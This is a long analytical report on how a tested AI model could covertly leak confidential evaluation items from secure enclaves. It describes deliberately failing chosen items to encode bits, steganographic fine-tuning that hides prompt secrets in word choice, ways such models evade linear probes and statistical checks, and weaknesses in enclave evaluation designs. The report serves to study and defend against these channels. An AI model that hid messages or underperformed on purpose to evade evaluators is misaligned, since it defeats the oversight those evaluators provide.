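For a model that gets 80% of the items right when it tries, *p* is 0.2 and *C* is 0.62 bits. Item-by-item results for 200 items could therefore carry about 124 bits, instead of the 200 they could carry if the model made no ordinary mistakes.

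Harder tests carry fewer bits per item. By the same formula, a model can send 0.86 bits per item on a test where it succeeds 95% of the time when it tries, 0.32 where it succeeds half the time, and only 0.05 where it succeeds a tenth of the time. The same test can therefore carry more bits as models improve.

A model that used the full capacity would be easy to notice. *The Log-Volume of Optimal Codes for Memoryless Channels* (2013) gives the mix of signals that achieves this capacity. For *p* = 0.2, the model would have to fail about 56% of the items on purpose, which would lower its score from 80% to about 35%. The next table uses the same paper's expressions to show how much a model could send over 200 items if it deliberately failed fewer of them.

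| Items failed on purpose | Average score | Bits per item | Bits for 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 0.11 | 22 |
| 10% | 72% | 0.21 | 41 |
| 56% | 35% | 0.62 | 124 |

A drop of four percentage points is enough to hide 22 bits in the item-by-item results, yet an evaluator could easily attribute it to a slightly weaker model. A normal-looking score therefore doesn't rule out hidden data in those results.

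Capacity is a limit on reliable communication, and reaching it requires a code that spreads each message over many uses of the channel so that the receiver can correct errors. A stateless model cannot build such a code across the items of one test because it processes each item without access to the others. The evaluator may accidentally provide some of the needed repetition by grouping items by topic, since a model that fails one topic then sends the same signal a dozen times in a row. That repetition made the score of zero out of twelve in the power-grid example a clear signal, although any single wrong answer would have meant little.

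The tested party can also spread a message over several versions. Each version then uses the channel once for each item, and the receiver needs at least 33 versions instead of 20 to identify an item on the list of a million. Short codes carry somewhat less than the channel's capacity, so the practical number would be higher.

The tested party also benefits from seeing the results for one version before it trains the next. *Two-stage coding over the Z-channel* deals with this kind of feedback, which mathematicians have also studied as a "half-lie game". The game resembles twenty questions, except that one of the two answers, such as "no", may be false. A player who hears each answer before asking the next question can recheck doubtful answers. In the same way, the tested party could train a later version to recheck the items that earlier versions left uncertain.

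This assumes that mistakes occur independently, which is doubtful for models. If an item is too hard, every version will fail it, and repetition will not help. In the extreme case, the receiver would never identify the hardest fifth of the items but could read the others without error after 20 versions. Real models probably fall between these cases, because some of their mistakes recur and others depend on chance.

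### Precise scores and the answer key

When the harness marks answers right or wrong, each item adds either one point or none to the total. Some machine learning competitions use a finer measure called log-loss, which also depends on how confident the model was. If the model gave probability *q* to the correct answer, the loss for that item is −ln *q*, and the score is the average loss over all items. The loss is about 0.1 when *q* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *q* is 0.01.

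A single exact log-loss score can reveal the whole answer key, as *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves. Without seeing the questions or training a model, an attacker can submit carefully chosen probabilities and work out the answers from the score.

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler construction. For a test of yes-or-no questions, the attacker assigns a different prime number *p* to each question and submits *p*/(1 + *p*) as the probability of "yes". With five questions and the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the submitted probabilities are 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. Suppose the correct answers are no, yes, yes, no, yes.

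1. The server returns the score, which is about 0.747.
2. The attacker computes *e*^(−5 × score), which undoes the logarithm and the averaging.
3. The attacker multiplies the result by 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912, the product of the denominators before simplification, and gets 165.
4. The only way to write 165 as a product of primes is 3 × 5 × 11. These belong to the second, third and fifth items, so the answer to those items is "yes".

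The method works for any number of items, and powers of primes extend it to questions with more than two possible answers. The attacker must know the number of items, choose the probability for each position on the list, and receive a score that covers all the items and has enough digits to distinguish every possible answer key.

That last condition is hard to meet. The 2020 paper points out that a score with *d* significant digits has at most 10^*d* possible values, whereas *n* yes-or-no questions have 2^*n* possible answer keys. By the log₂ *N* bound, each digit can therefore reveal at most about 3.3 answers. A score rounded to four digits can reveal no more than 13 answers, and a complete key for 200 items would need at least 61 digits. Releasing a second measure alongside the log-loss roughly doubles the number of answers a given precision can reveal.

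The 2021 experiments are consistent with this. On an ordinary computer, whose standard number format holds about 15 digits, one score always revealed the full key for tests of up to ten items. Above 47 items, the accuracy fell to zero. As with the twenty versions, Aggarwal and colleagues got around the single-score limit by having the same items scored repeatedly. They submitted many sets of probabilities and recovered a few answers from each score. With 5,000 scores, they recovered all 25,000 labels in a set of film reviews in about 53 milliseconds of computation.

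Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) show in *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* that an attacker can recover the answer key from a score with noise of up to *τ* if every pair of possible keys would produce scores at least 2*τ* apart. The attacker can widen these gaps by submitting more extreme probabilities, because log-loss has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. With exact arithmetic, the attack can therefore succeed against any fixed bound on the noise.

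With ordinary precision, noise does reduce how much a score reveals. In the log-loss experiments, a single score fully revealed keys of up to 12 answers with noise of 0.01, 8 with noise of 0.1 and 6 with noise of 1. The first figure is higher than the ten answers recovered without noise because the noisy experiments used a slower method, which compared the score with every possible answer key.

These attacks differ from a covert channel in a confidential evaluation. In the papers, the attacker learns the answer at each position without seeing the questions. In an evaluation, the model sees every question but not the answer key, and a stateless model does not know a question's position. The tested party mainly wants to learn the questions.

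*Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* also considers a setting closer to an evaluation, a competition in which entrants submit a model and the organizer keeps the questions. It builds the attack into a small neural network that ignores its input and always outputs the same chosen probabilities. The loss on a single item then reveals that item's label. Because every prediction is the same, the average loss over a whole test would reveal only how many items have each label, which is the same kind of count that a total score reveals in a stateless run.

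Log-loss could reveal more than a count if the model did look at its input. The model could vary its confidence depending on which candidate question it recognized, so that each candidate added a different amount to the score. The receiver might then work out which candidates were in the test. This extrapolates from the published results, and it would work only on questions the model could answer well enough to control its own loss. Rounding would still limit the leak. A log-loss score with four significant digits carries at most about 13 bits, too few to pick out one question from a list of a million.

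## Experiments with models trained to hide prompt contents in text

At one bit per token, 200 free-text answers of 100 tokens each could carry 20,000 bits, but only if a model can learn to choose every token according to a code. Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) ran the first direct test of this in *TrojanStego*. They fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models until the models hid a secret from the prompt in the wording of ordinary answers.

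The experiments assume that an attacker publishes a useful-looking model on a site such as Hugging Face, and a company downloads it to work on internal documents. The attacker never sees the prompts and only reads what the company publishes or sends out. Although this scenario doesn't involve an evaluation, a tested party is in much the same position if any of the model's text leaves the enclave.

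### Four letters in 32 tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually has several acceptable choices for the next one. Meier and colleagues split the vocabulary into two groups, one for 0 and the other for 1, and trained the models to choose each token from the group that matched the next bit of the secret. A receiver who knows the groups can recover the bits from the text.

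The two models, Llama 3 and Ministral, each had about 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Each secret was a string of four lowercase letters, placed in the prompt after the label "Key:" and followed by an everyday request, such as how to get a harbor slip for a sailboat. The model also had a separate instruction never to mention the key. The code used eight bits per letter, so the first 32 tokens of an answer held the whole secret.

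A four-letter secret has 456,976 possible values, enough to identify one question in a list of almost half a million. It carries just under 19 bits of information, although the code used 32 bits to encode it. The work took about 370 hours of computing on high-end AI chips, which any company or state that trains its own models could easily afford.

The table shows how often the receiver recovered all 32 bits of a secret after full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. None of these secrets had appeared in training.

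| Model | Requests seen in training | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 87.4% | 56.1% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 78.0% | 59.7% |

Meier and colleagues describe the 87% in their abstract as accuracy on "held-out prompts", but the detailed results show that only the secrets were new and that the models had seen the requests before. The second column is more relevant to an evaluator, because the tested party cannot train on test items it has never seen.

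The models had learned a rule, not just memorized particular secrets. On familiar requests, Llama did no better with secrets from its training data (86.5%) than with new ones.

Its errors were concentrated in certain answers, and Ministral's were even more so. On new requests, Ministral got 92.1% of the bits right. If the errors had occurred independently, only about 7% of its answers would have been perfect, but almost 60% were. In the rest, an average of about six of the 32 bits were wrong. A receiver would therefore get many exact messages and a smaller number of badly garbled ones.

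Repetition removes most of these errors. If the receiver sees three answers that carry the same secret and takes the more common value for each bit, exact recovery on familiar requests rises to 100% for Llama and 97% for Ministral. An evaluator could accidentally provide this repetition, for instance by running each item several times to average out random variation and releasing all the answers.

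Meier and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights and takes less compute than full fine-tuning. For Llama, it did about as well as full fine-tuning on familiar requests. It did much worse on new ones, where exact recovery was 26.7% for Llama and 15.2% for Ministral.

The models still encoded the secret, with little loss of accuracy, when its label was "Password" or "Secret" or when unrelated text came before it. When long text surrounded the secret on both sides, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71% (guessing would give 50%). It also fell, to between 80% and 89%, when the secret was longer than the 32 bits used in training. Meier and colleagues expect more varied training to help with both problems. Test items are often long, with the revealing detail somewhere in the middle, so a real channel would have to work under these conditions.

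### A second group's results

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) repeated the experiment in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* and extended it to a model with 70 billion parameters. They pointed out that a defender who collects enough output can easily work out the original code, so they also tried codes that are harder to read without a key. In their main experiment, the prompt contained a Wikipedia passage to summarize, followed by a labeled four-letter secret. The next table gives the share of new secrets that the receiver recovered exactly.

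| Model | Training | Original code | Best harder code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, 8 billion | Full | 75% | 75% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | LoRA | 36% | 41% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Full | 46% | 61% |
| Llama, 8 billion | LoRA | 38% | 48% |
| Llama, 70 billion | LoRA | 9% | 19% |

The low figures for the largest model are poor evidence that size protects against leaks. Westphal and colleagues trained it on only a fifteenth as many examples as the smaller models, and only with LoRA. They write that it still roughly matched the smaller Llama, but the smaller model reached 38% to 48% on the same Wikipedia prompts.

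They also tested the original code on requests like those in the first study. With full fine-tuning, they recovered 41% of secrets from Llama and 63% from Ministral. These rates are closer to what Meier and colleagues found on new requests than to their headline figure. The two studies used different versions of Llama and training texts of different lengths, among other differences, so it is hard to say what caused the gap. They did reproduce the basic result that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to hide secrets in text.

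The channel often failed when the prompt style changed. With the original code, the share of secrets recovered from the fully fine-tuned Ministral dropped from 75% on Wikipedia summaries to 2% on two sets of general instructions. The LoRA version started at 36% and did not drop. Models trained on everyday requests recovered between 0% and 5% of secrets on Wikipedia summaries, but the best of them recovered 61% on a different set of general instructions, down from 78%. Westphal and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants a channel to work on many kinds of prompt needs large and diverse training data.

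An evaluator might not be able to break the channel by putting the items in an unusual format, because the tested party reads the harness before approving it, and the harness normally contains the fixed text around each item. If the tested party still had time to change its weights, it could train on that format with invented items.

### Lost accuracy

A model that has to choose each word from half of its vocabulary will sometimes be unable to use the best one. Meier and colleagues measured how much this lowered performance on five standard benchmarks. The fully fine-tuned Llama lost 11.3% on two tests of knowledge and reasoning but did as well as the original on two others. The largest losses were on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions about the form of its answer, with Llama losing up to 19.4% and Ministral up to 55.3%. Meier and colleagues suspect that such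 instructions leave too few acceptable words for the code to work.

Westphal and colleagues found similar damage. Models trained only to hide secrets lost at least nine percentage points when averaged over four other benchmarks, and the fully fine-tuned Ministral lost more than 30. They thought nobody would deploy such a model. When they also trained the models on ordinary instructions, the average loss fell to between about three and seven points for the LoRA models, and the receiver recovered about as many secrets as before or more. The fully fine-tuned Ministral still lost more than 20 points.

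A later study, *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), reports even smaller performance losses. Five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters lost 1% to 8% on average across six benchmarks, while the receiver recovered 58% to 79% of secrets exactly.

Lower scores are therefore an unreliable warning, and less reliable in 2026 than in 2025, because an evaluator can easily mistake a loss of a few points for a sign of a slightly weaker model.

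### Human raters

Meier and colleagues also asked people to spot the altered models. Three raters judged 200 single answers, half of them from an altered model, and 100 pairs of answers, one from an altered model and one from the original. The table shows the accuracy of the raters' majority vote, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Task | Ministral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a single answer | 80% | 79% |
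| Pick the altered answer from a pair | 86% | 91% |

The raters noticed odd spellings and unexpected capital letters. These occurred where the natural next token belonged to the wrong group, so the model wrote a different one.

In the paper's abstract, including the version published at the EMNLP conference, Meier and colleagues claim that the models "can evade human detection". Their own experiment is evidence against this, since the raters were right about four times out of five even without an original to compare. Meier and colleagues reply that the raters knew some answers might come from an altered model, while ordinary users would not suspect anything. That is a fair point about a company that downloads a model from the internet, but it does not apply to an evaluator who already worries about covert channels and would read the answers with that in mind.

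An evaluator would also have many answers from the same model, so weak signs could add up. But a rater who is right 80% of the time will raise many false alarms if most tested models are honest, and some honest models also write oddly.

The altered models also wrote much less, because their training examples were short. Llama's average answer shrank from 235 tokens to 147, and Ministral's from 176 to 70. Meier and colleagues expect that an attacker with more computing power would match the original lengths, so evaluators should not rely on short answers as a sign. The odd spellings may also be easier to avoid. Apart from the fully fine-tuned Ministral, the models in the Westphal study produced text about as coherent as the originals' by automatic measures, though the study used no human raters.

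### Rewriting the text and retraining the model

Meier and colleagues argue that rewriting an answer would destroy the hidden message, but did not test this by rewriting answers and trying to decode them. They reason that each replaced token has an even chance of falling in the wrong group, and that an added or deleted token shifts every bit after it.

They did test whether the receiver needs the beginning of the answer. It can start later because the models repeat the secret as they write. From the second stretch of 32 tokens, the receiver got about 98% of the bits right for Llama and 87% to 89% for Ministral, and accuracy was only slightly lower from the third stretch. A light edit that leaves 32 tokens in a row untouched may therefore leave the secret readable. Rewriting may also fail against other codes. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025) found that paraphrasing was not fully effective against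 hidden messages that models had learned to pass each other because of badly chosen training rewards.

Further training on harmless examples worked much better. After about 1,500 examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65%, and the receiver could no longer recover any complete secret. After 7,000 examples, the bits were no more accurate than guesses.

This remedy suits a company that has downloaded a model and can freely modify it. An evaluator would need the tested party's cooperation to retrain the model, and the retrained model's test scores might not apply to the model that party deploys.

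### Why odd statistics prove little

An evaluator might look for hidden messages by checking whether the text is statistically unusual. Two common measures are perplexity, which rises when the words are harder to predict, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which rises as one model's word probabilities differ more from another's. Westphal and colleagues argue that neither is good evidence of hidden messages, because any fine-tuning changes a model's word choices. In their experiments, both measures rose in the altered models but mostly stayed within the range they consider typical of heavy fine-tuning.

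Westphal and colleagues also calculate how small the change could be in theory. In their example, the model's most likely next token has a probability of 50% and the second most likely has 30%, and the code requires the second. Making that token the most likely one takes a KL divergence of only about 0.04 bits. They apply this to a code that hides ten bits in every token and conclude that even a payload this large need not be noticeable.

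The example is too favorable to the attacker. A code that hides ten bits per token needs 1,024 groups of tokens, and the required group would rarely contain the model's first or second choice. The model would usually have to write a much less likely token, which would change the statistics far more. The calculation gives a minimum, and no experiment in the paper comes close to ten bits per token. The argument is more convincing for the one bit per token that Westphal and colleagues tested.

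Classical methods for detecting steganography compare a suspicious text with a known distribution of innocent text. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues consider it infeasible to know that distribution for a model that may be hiding its reasoning. An evaluator who receives a new model with no honest version to compare it to has the same problem.

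### Reading the secret from inside the model

Westphal and colleagues therefore examined the model's internals. As a model writes, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from those numbers. If a model is encoding a secret, a probe should be able to read that secret from its activations more easily than from the original model's.

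Westphal and colleagues tested this with 1,000 secrets, in prompts unlike those used in training. A defender who knew the code could train one probe for each bit. In most of the altered models, these probes got 95% to 100% of the bits right at the final layer, compared with about 60% in the originals. Without the code, a defender could train a probe to predict the secret itself. This gave a weaker signal, but the probe generally did better on the altered models than on the originals. Westphal and colleagues put the overall advantage at up to 33%. The difference was least clear for the fully fine-tuned Ministral.

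They also trained models whose output nobody could decode, even with the key. The probes that predicted the secret still did better on these models than on the originals, again except for the fully fine-tuned Ministral. A defender may therefore be able to detect that a model is encoding something even if they can't read the message.

To use this method, the defender needs access to the activations, which an evaluator could have only through agreed code inside the enclave. The defender also needs an honest model for comparison, since the probes got 60% of the bits right even in models that hid nothing. Someone also has to decide beforehand what the probe should look for. A probe trained to find four-letter strings would not detect a model that signals whether a question concerns power grids.

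Westphal and colleagues warned that special training might defeat the probes. *Now You (Still) See Me* confirms this for all five of its models, which evaded both linear probes and a more flexible kind. Both kinds worked again on a specially designed set of test prompts. A tested party that knew about those prompts could presumably try to train against them too, so this encouraging result may not last.

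### Larger models and unaltered models

The models in these experiments are small by the standards of 2026. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) fine-tuned six models with 30 to 975 billion parameters to hide numbers from the prompt in answers to unrelated questions. The models learned this readily. Some leading models could do it without special training, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which needed only a description of the task. In several cases, a second model that checked the answers found nothing suspicious. Schulz and colleagues mostly used formatting, such as capital letters and extra spaces, which a harness could strip out more easily than word choices.

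The models were much worse at carrying out a hidden calculation, such as a running total, by writing the intermediate steps into innocent-looking text. They usually got the first few steps right and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models computed those first steps internally and copied the results into the text. That ability would probably be enough for a covert channel in an evaluation, because a model can identify whether a question concerns power grids without a long chain of steps.

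A model can leak part of its prompt even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number, told them to protect it and asked them for harmless things, such as a list of random numbers. All eight refused to reveal the secret when asked directly. Fairoze and colleagues then trained a small language model to guess the secret from the harmless answers. Under the best conditions for the attacker, it recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude. Two of the eight models showed no measurable leakage for secrets of four or more digits.

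The leak probably occurs because a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, which lets an attacker infer the number from its absence. When the prompt contained several numbers, the attacker could recover only the protected one. For Claude and GPT-5.4, more forceful instructions to keep the secret made the leak worse. An evaluator who adds "keep this question confidential" to every prompt might therefore make leaks worse, although the experiment covered only numbers. Open-ended requests leaked almost nothing.

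A second experiment by Fairoze and colleagues is closer to an evaluator's concerns. The prompt contained a random selection of 15 personal facts about a user, such as health conditions, and Claude wrote routine texts for that user. A classifier trained on such texts then guessed which facts had been in the prompt. It detected 64% of the facts that were present, including some that never came up in the text, and wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent. The experiment used only one user's profile, and with so many false alarms, a single text would be weak evidence. But a tested party can train such a classifier by running its own model as often as it likes.

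### From labeled strings to test items

In all experiments with deliberately trained models so far, the secret was a short string or a list of numbers, separate from the request, that the model only had to copy. In an evaluation, the secret is usually the question itself, and a plain answer already reveals what the question was about. Hiding information in the wording of answers would help the tested party most where an evaluator has removed revealing passages from the answers, or where a test item contains long background documents that the answer barely mentions.

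Copying a whole test question would take a much longer answer than copying four letters. At eight bits per character and one bit per token, a 100-word question of about 600 characters would need an answer of 4,800 tokens. That is 150 times the length of the messages in the first study, whose models already made more errors with 40-bit secrets. Sending a question's number on a list of likely questions would take only about 20 bits, but the model would have to recognize the question and recall its number. None of these experiments measured that skill, which differs from copying letters that follow the word "Key".

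The most similar experiment on scores comes from *πCreds*, the study of credentials in which a model can hide a yes-or-no fact in the last digit of a score. Using real Amazon purchase records, it tested models fine-tuned to do this. Requiring each score to stay close to the original model's score substantially limited the attack, but *πCreds* treats its results as a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could do. The model in that experiment writes the score itself, however, while a model under evaluation could change its score only by failing particular items.

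None of these studies used deliberate failures or refusals to carry hidden information. Both would probably be easier to train than a code in the wording, because the model would not have to control individual tokens. An experiment on deliberate failures would need to measure how often the model fails unseen questions on the chosen topic, and how often it mistakenly fails other questions.

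## What the enclave evaluations run so far protect against

Several groups have built systems for confidential evaluations, and some have tried them with real evaluators and AI companies. None of the four systems below has a threat model (the list of attacks a design should withstand) that includes weights trained to leak test items. The designers mainly wanted to keep test items out of training data. *TRUCE* cites an estimate that researchers had exposed 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks to closed models just by testing those models.

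*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) and the AI company Anthropic. *TRUCE*, also from 2024, is a platform by Microsoft Research India. For *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype at the University of Cambridge. The most recent case is a 2026 trial that Trask and colleagues describe in *Double Blind Evals*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) each ran one evaluation of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

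| System | Weights | Test items | Release | Receiver | Attacks considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot | GPT-2, from Anthropic | Five rows of a public biology dataset, from UK AISI | Test results | The researcher who started the run | Snooping by the cloud company or the other party |
| *TRUCE* | Any model (public ones in its trials) | Any private benchmark (public ones in its trials) | Test results | Everyone, on a public leaderboard | Snooping by whichever parties the others distrust |
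| *Attestable Audits* | Llama 3.1, a public model | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | One overall result per audit | Everyone, through a public log | Network and physical attacks, code that falsifies results |
| Gemini evaluations | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, from Google DeepMind | Secret prompts from MLCommons and Singapore AISI | The model's responses | AVERI and Singapore AISI | Snooping by the cloud company, hidden code that uses the network |

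### Public material in the 2024 pilot

The 2024 pilot tested whether two organizations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. Each side put a mock version of its material on its own server, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real material. Staff on both sides then reviewed and signed the code, and the enclave fetched the model and the data. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds on a joint call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files, run the test and return the results.

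Nothing in the pilot was secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes it as a trial run for a higher-stakes case in which both the model and the data would need to be private. Anthropic also supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, so it had not trained the weights itself. The pilot therefore could not show how well the arrangement works when the tested party prepares its weights specifically for the evaluation.

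The system lets a researcher on either side propose a test, and the results go to whomever the two sides authorize. If the tested party's own researcher started a run on the same terms as in the pilot, the tested party would receive the results. Both sides could also consult a log of every action in the project. An evaluator would have to keep failed items and running times out of that log, since both depend on the model's answers.

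### Systems that publish their results

In both *TRUCE* and *Attestable Audits*, everyone always receives the results, including the tested party. One benchmark in the *TRUCE* trials has 5,153 items, so a total score on it can carry at most 12.3 bits.

A model owner can request an evaluation on any private benchmark on the *TRUCE* platform, but the benchmark's owner has to agree. A benchmark owner who keeps agreeing to test new versions supplies the repeated results required for an attack on fixed items. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading AI company tested 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best score. That is more than the roughly 20 versions the attack requires with item-by-item results, which a leaderboard of total scores does not provide.

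*TRUCE* also offers a purely cryptographic method that doesn't depend on secure hardware. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, it took about 12 seconds per item, roughly 230 times as long as the enclave. This stronger protection would not narrow the covert channel, because it prevents anyone from learning anything "other than the results of the computation", and the weights still determine those results.

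The platform uses a spot check to guard against a dishonest benchmark owner, who might pass off poor items as good ones. The owner first commits to the whole set, and an auditor then inspects 100 items chosen at random. If fewer than 95% of the items in the set were good, the chance that all 100 would pass would be at most about 0.6%. A similar check would not work for model weights, because a person can judge a benchmark item by reading it but cannot tell from a few weights whether a model leaks.

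Of the four groups, Schnabl and colleagues come closest to naming the problem. They cite research on models that deliberately underperform in tests, and they require the enclave to keep no data between sessions, partly to prevent covert channels. They also restrict the model's code to a sandbox so that malicious code cannot falsify the audit. However, the attackers in their threat model are people who intercept network traffic or have privileged access to the machine. Clearing the memory stops a model from passing items to a later session, and the sandbox protects the accuracy of the result, but neither measure affects what the model can encode in a published score.

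Each audit releases a single overall result, which limits the channel. With 500 prompts, the number of right answers can carry at most 9 bits. However, extra detail can easily raise this limit. *Attestable Audits* reports that on a test of general knowledge, the model got 51.4% of the answers right, or 57.4% excluding answers that the grading code could not parse. Anyone can work out from these two figures that 52 of the 500 answers could not be parsed. For a secret test, releasing both figures would raise the limit to 17 bits. It would also give the model an easy way to send data, since each answer in the wrong format adds to the count of unparsed answers.

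The public log includes a hash of the test, so the tested party can tell when an evaluator reuses a test. If the tested party had pieced together the whole test, it could also check its guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the logged hash. The evaluator could prevent both by adding fresh random data to the test before each audit, but the public then couldn't use the hashes to confirm that two models took the same test.

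### The argument for hidden code

In the Gemini evaluations, both sides supplied real secrets. MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks, contributed prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore AISI used its own prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

Google's secrets included parts of the inference code, so the evaluators could not read everything that would run, as the two sides had done in 2024. *Double Blind Evals* argues that an evaluator can safely accept hidden code under one condition:

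1. Every program consists of smaller functions, which consist of still smaller ones. At some level the pieces are so elementary, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that they contain no trade secrets.
2. Public machine learning libraries clearly separate functions that use the network from functions that only calculate.
3. The tested party may therefore black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. No function on the list may send data out of the enclave or write it to a place from which it would leave.
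4. Hidden code that calls only such functions cannot send the test items out.

An evaluator can use the same rule to hide its grading code from the tested party.

The third step is the weak one. Any program that runs a model has to write the model's answer somewhere, and the harness collects it from there to produce the release. Under a strict reading, the condition would therefore forbid the model from answering. If the condition makes an exception for answers, the conclusion no longer follows, because an answer can carry information about the item.

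The approved list would not prevent the failure in the power-grid example. A neural network consists almost entirely of additions, multiplications and similar calculations, all of which would be on the list. A model needs no other operations to recognize a question about power grids and answer it wrongly. The rule that links the topic to the failure can be stored in the weights, which the list does not restrict.

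Trask and colleagues introduce their method with the Millionaires' Problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They upload their balances to an enclave, which reports only who has more. The example assumes that both are honest. A dishonest millionaire could enter a false balance of $500,000 and learn whether the other has more than that. Twenty comparisons, each with a different false balance, could find the right figure among a million possibilities. The enclave would work perfectly each time, but the dishonest millionaire would choose what its output revealed. In an AI evaluation, the party whose model is being tested has much more freedom, because it supplies billions of numbers that together act as a program.

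The approved list is still worth having because the bit limits calculated earlier hold only if nothing except the agreed release leaves the enclave. Hidden code with a network connection could send the items out directly.

In the Gemini trial, the list was only partly in force, and AVERI accepted some uninspected code. According to Trask and colleagues, replacing all of Google's proprietary functions with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. The model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without a network. This design is sensible, but it does not prove that the uninspected code had no other way to send data out.

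### What Google could see

The trial still had a good defense against a covert channel, because only the evaluators received the model's responses. The general procedure in *Double Blind Evals* sends the evaluator only aggregate figures, but in this trial AVERI received the encrypted responses themselves, decrypted them and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses in either evaluation.

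AVERI received the full text of the responses, which is more than any of the other three systems released. This did no harm, because AVERI already had the prompts. If Google had hidden a message in the responses, Google would have needed some other way to read it.

Published scores could have given it one, but neither *Double Blind Evals* nor OpenMined's announcement contains any. Google's own announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), refers readers to the technical report for the findings, which are about the procedure rather than how safely the model behaved. The report names the hazards that AVERI's prompts covered, and Google staff co-wrote it, so Google knew the broad topics without any covert channel.

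The evaluators could still release more later. If AVERI published the share of unsafe responses for each of the five hazards named in the report, with 200 prompts on each, those five figures could carry up to 38 bits. An evaluator that finds dangerous behavior will usually want the developer to fix it, and it can hardly explain the problem without describing some of the responses. Withholding the release from the tested party works only if the evaluator continues to withhold it for as long as it uses the items.

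The enclave ran in Google's cloud, so Google could also measure the trial's running time and encrypted traffic. The traffic would have shown roughly how long each response was if the responses left one at a time, but only their total size if they left in a single batch. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Google examined the running time or the traffic, but an evaluator who wants to rule out output length as a carrier of hidden information also has to consider what the cloud company can observe.

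Google's several roles matter even more for the enclave itself. A cloud company normally has little reason to collude with the chip manufacturer to obtain the test items, but in this trial Google was both the cloud company and the tested party. Its services also signed and verified the attestation, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge increases the trust that evaluators must place in Google. They also say that outsiders cannot rebuild individual versions of the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. The source code is open, and outside parties have validated the build process. But if Google's service had verified a false attestation, AVERI might have sent its prompts to software it had not approved, and Google could then have read them directly, without a covert channel.

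None of this is evidence that Google cheated, and the trial strongly protected against the danger it mainly addressed, which was a company training on the test prompts. A company cannot train on prompts it has never received, and a few bits in a published score would not give it those prompts. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to become particularly important for highly sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or run by government bodies. A few bits matter much more in such tests, because even learning that a test covers a particular topic can be damaging.

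### Access to the model's internals

Evaluators increasingly want to see more than a model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find latent risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad academic agreement that deeper access allows closer scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make that access possible. It also notes a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

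Tlaie has since worked on such a system at Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the design and a test of it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They write for Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves the test used, so they have an interest in the test's success. Under the design, an evaluator could record a model's activations and change them to see how its behavior changes. The system would restrict and monitor the data that leaves the enclave.

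The test used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. In ordinary use, the model ran about 7% slower in the enclave than outside it. With the tools for examining its internals switched on, it ran about 33% slower. Most of the extra delay arose because the tools disable a shortcut that lets AI chips replay a recorded series of operations. Without the shortcut, the main processor has to send each instruction separately over an encrypted link.

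*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a similar arrangement. A standard interface would give evaluators analytical signals without revealing the weights, and an export system would limit how much anyone could extract. According to the paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production use, but the part specific to evaluations still has to be built and tested. The paper mentions "covert mechanisms" among the things such access could help find, which would presumably include a rule for leaking test items.

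Both proposals control what leaves the enclave mainly to reassure developers that their trade secrets won't leak. Test items also need to be kept from the developer, and the two aims can conflict. If the developer's staff check the results for trade secrets before the evaluator gets them, any information about the test items in those results reaches the developer. An automatic check using rules both sides have agreed on would avoid this.

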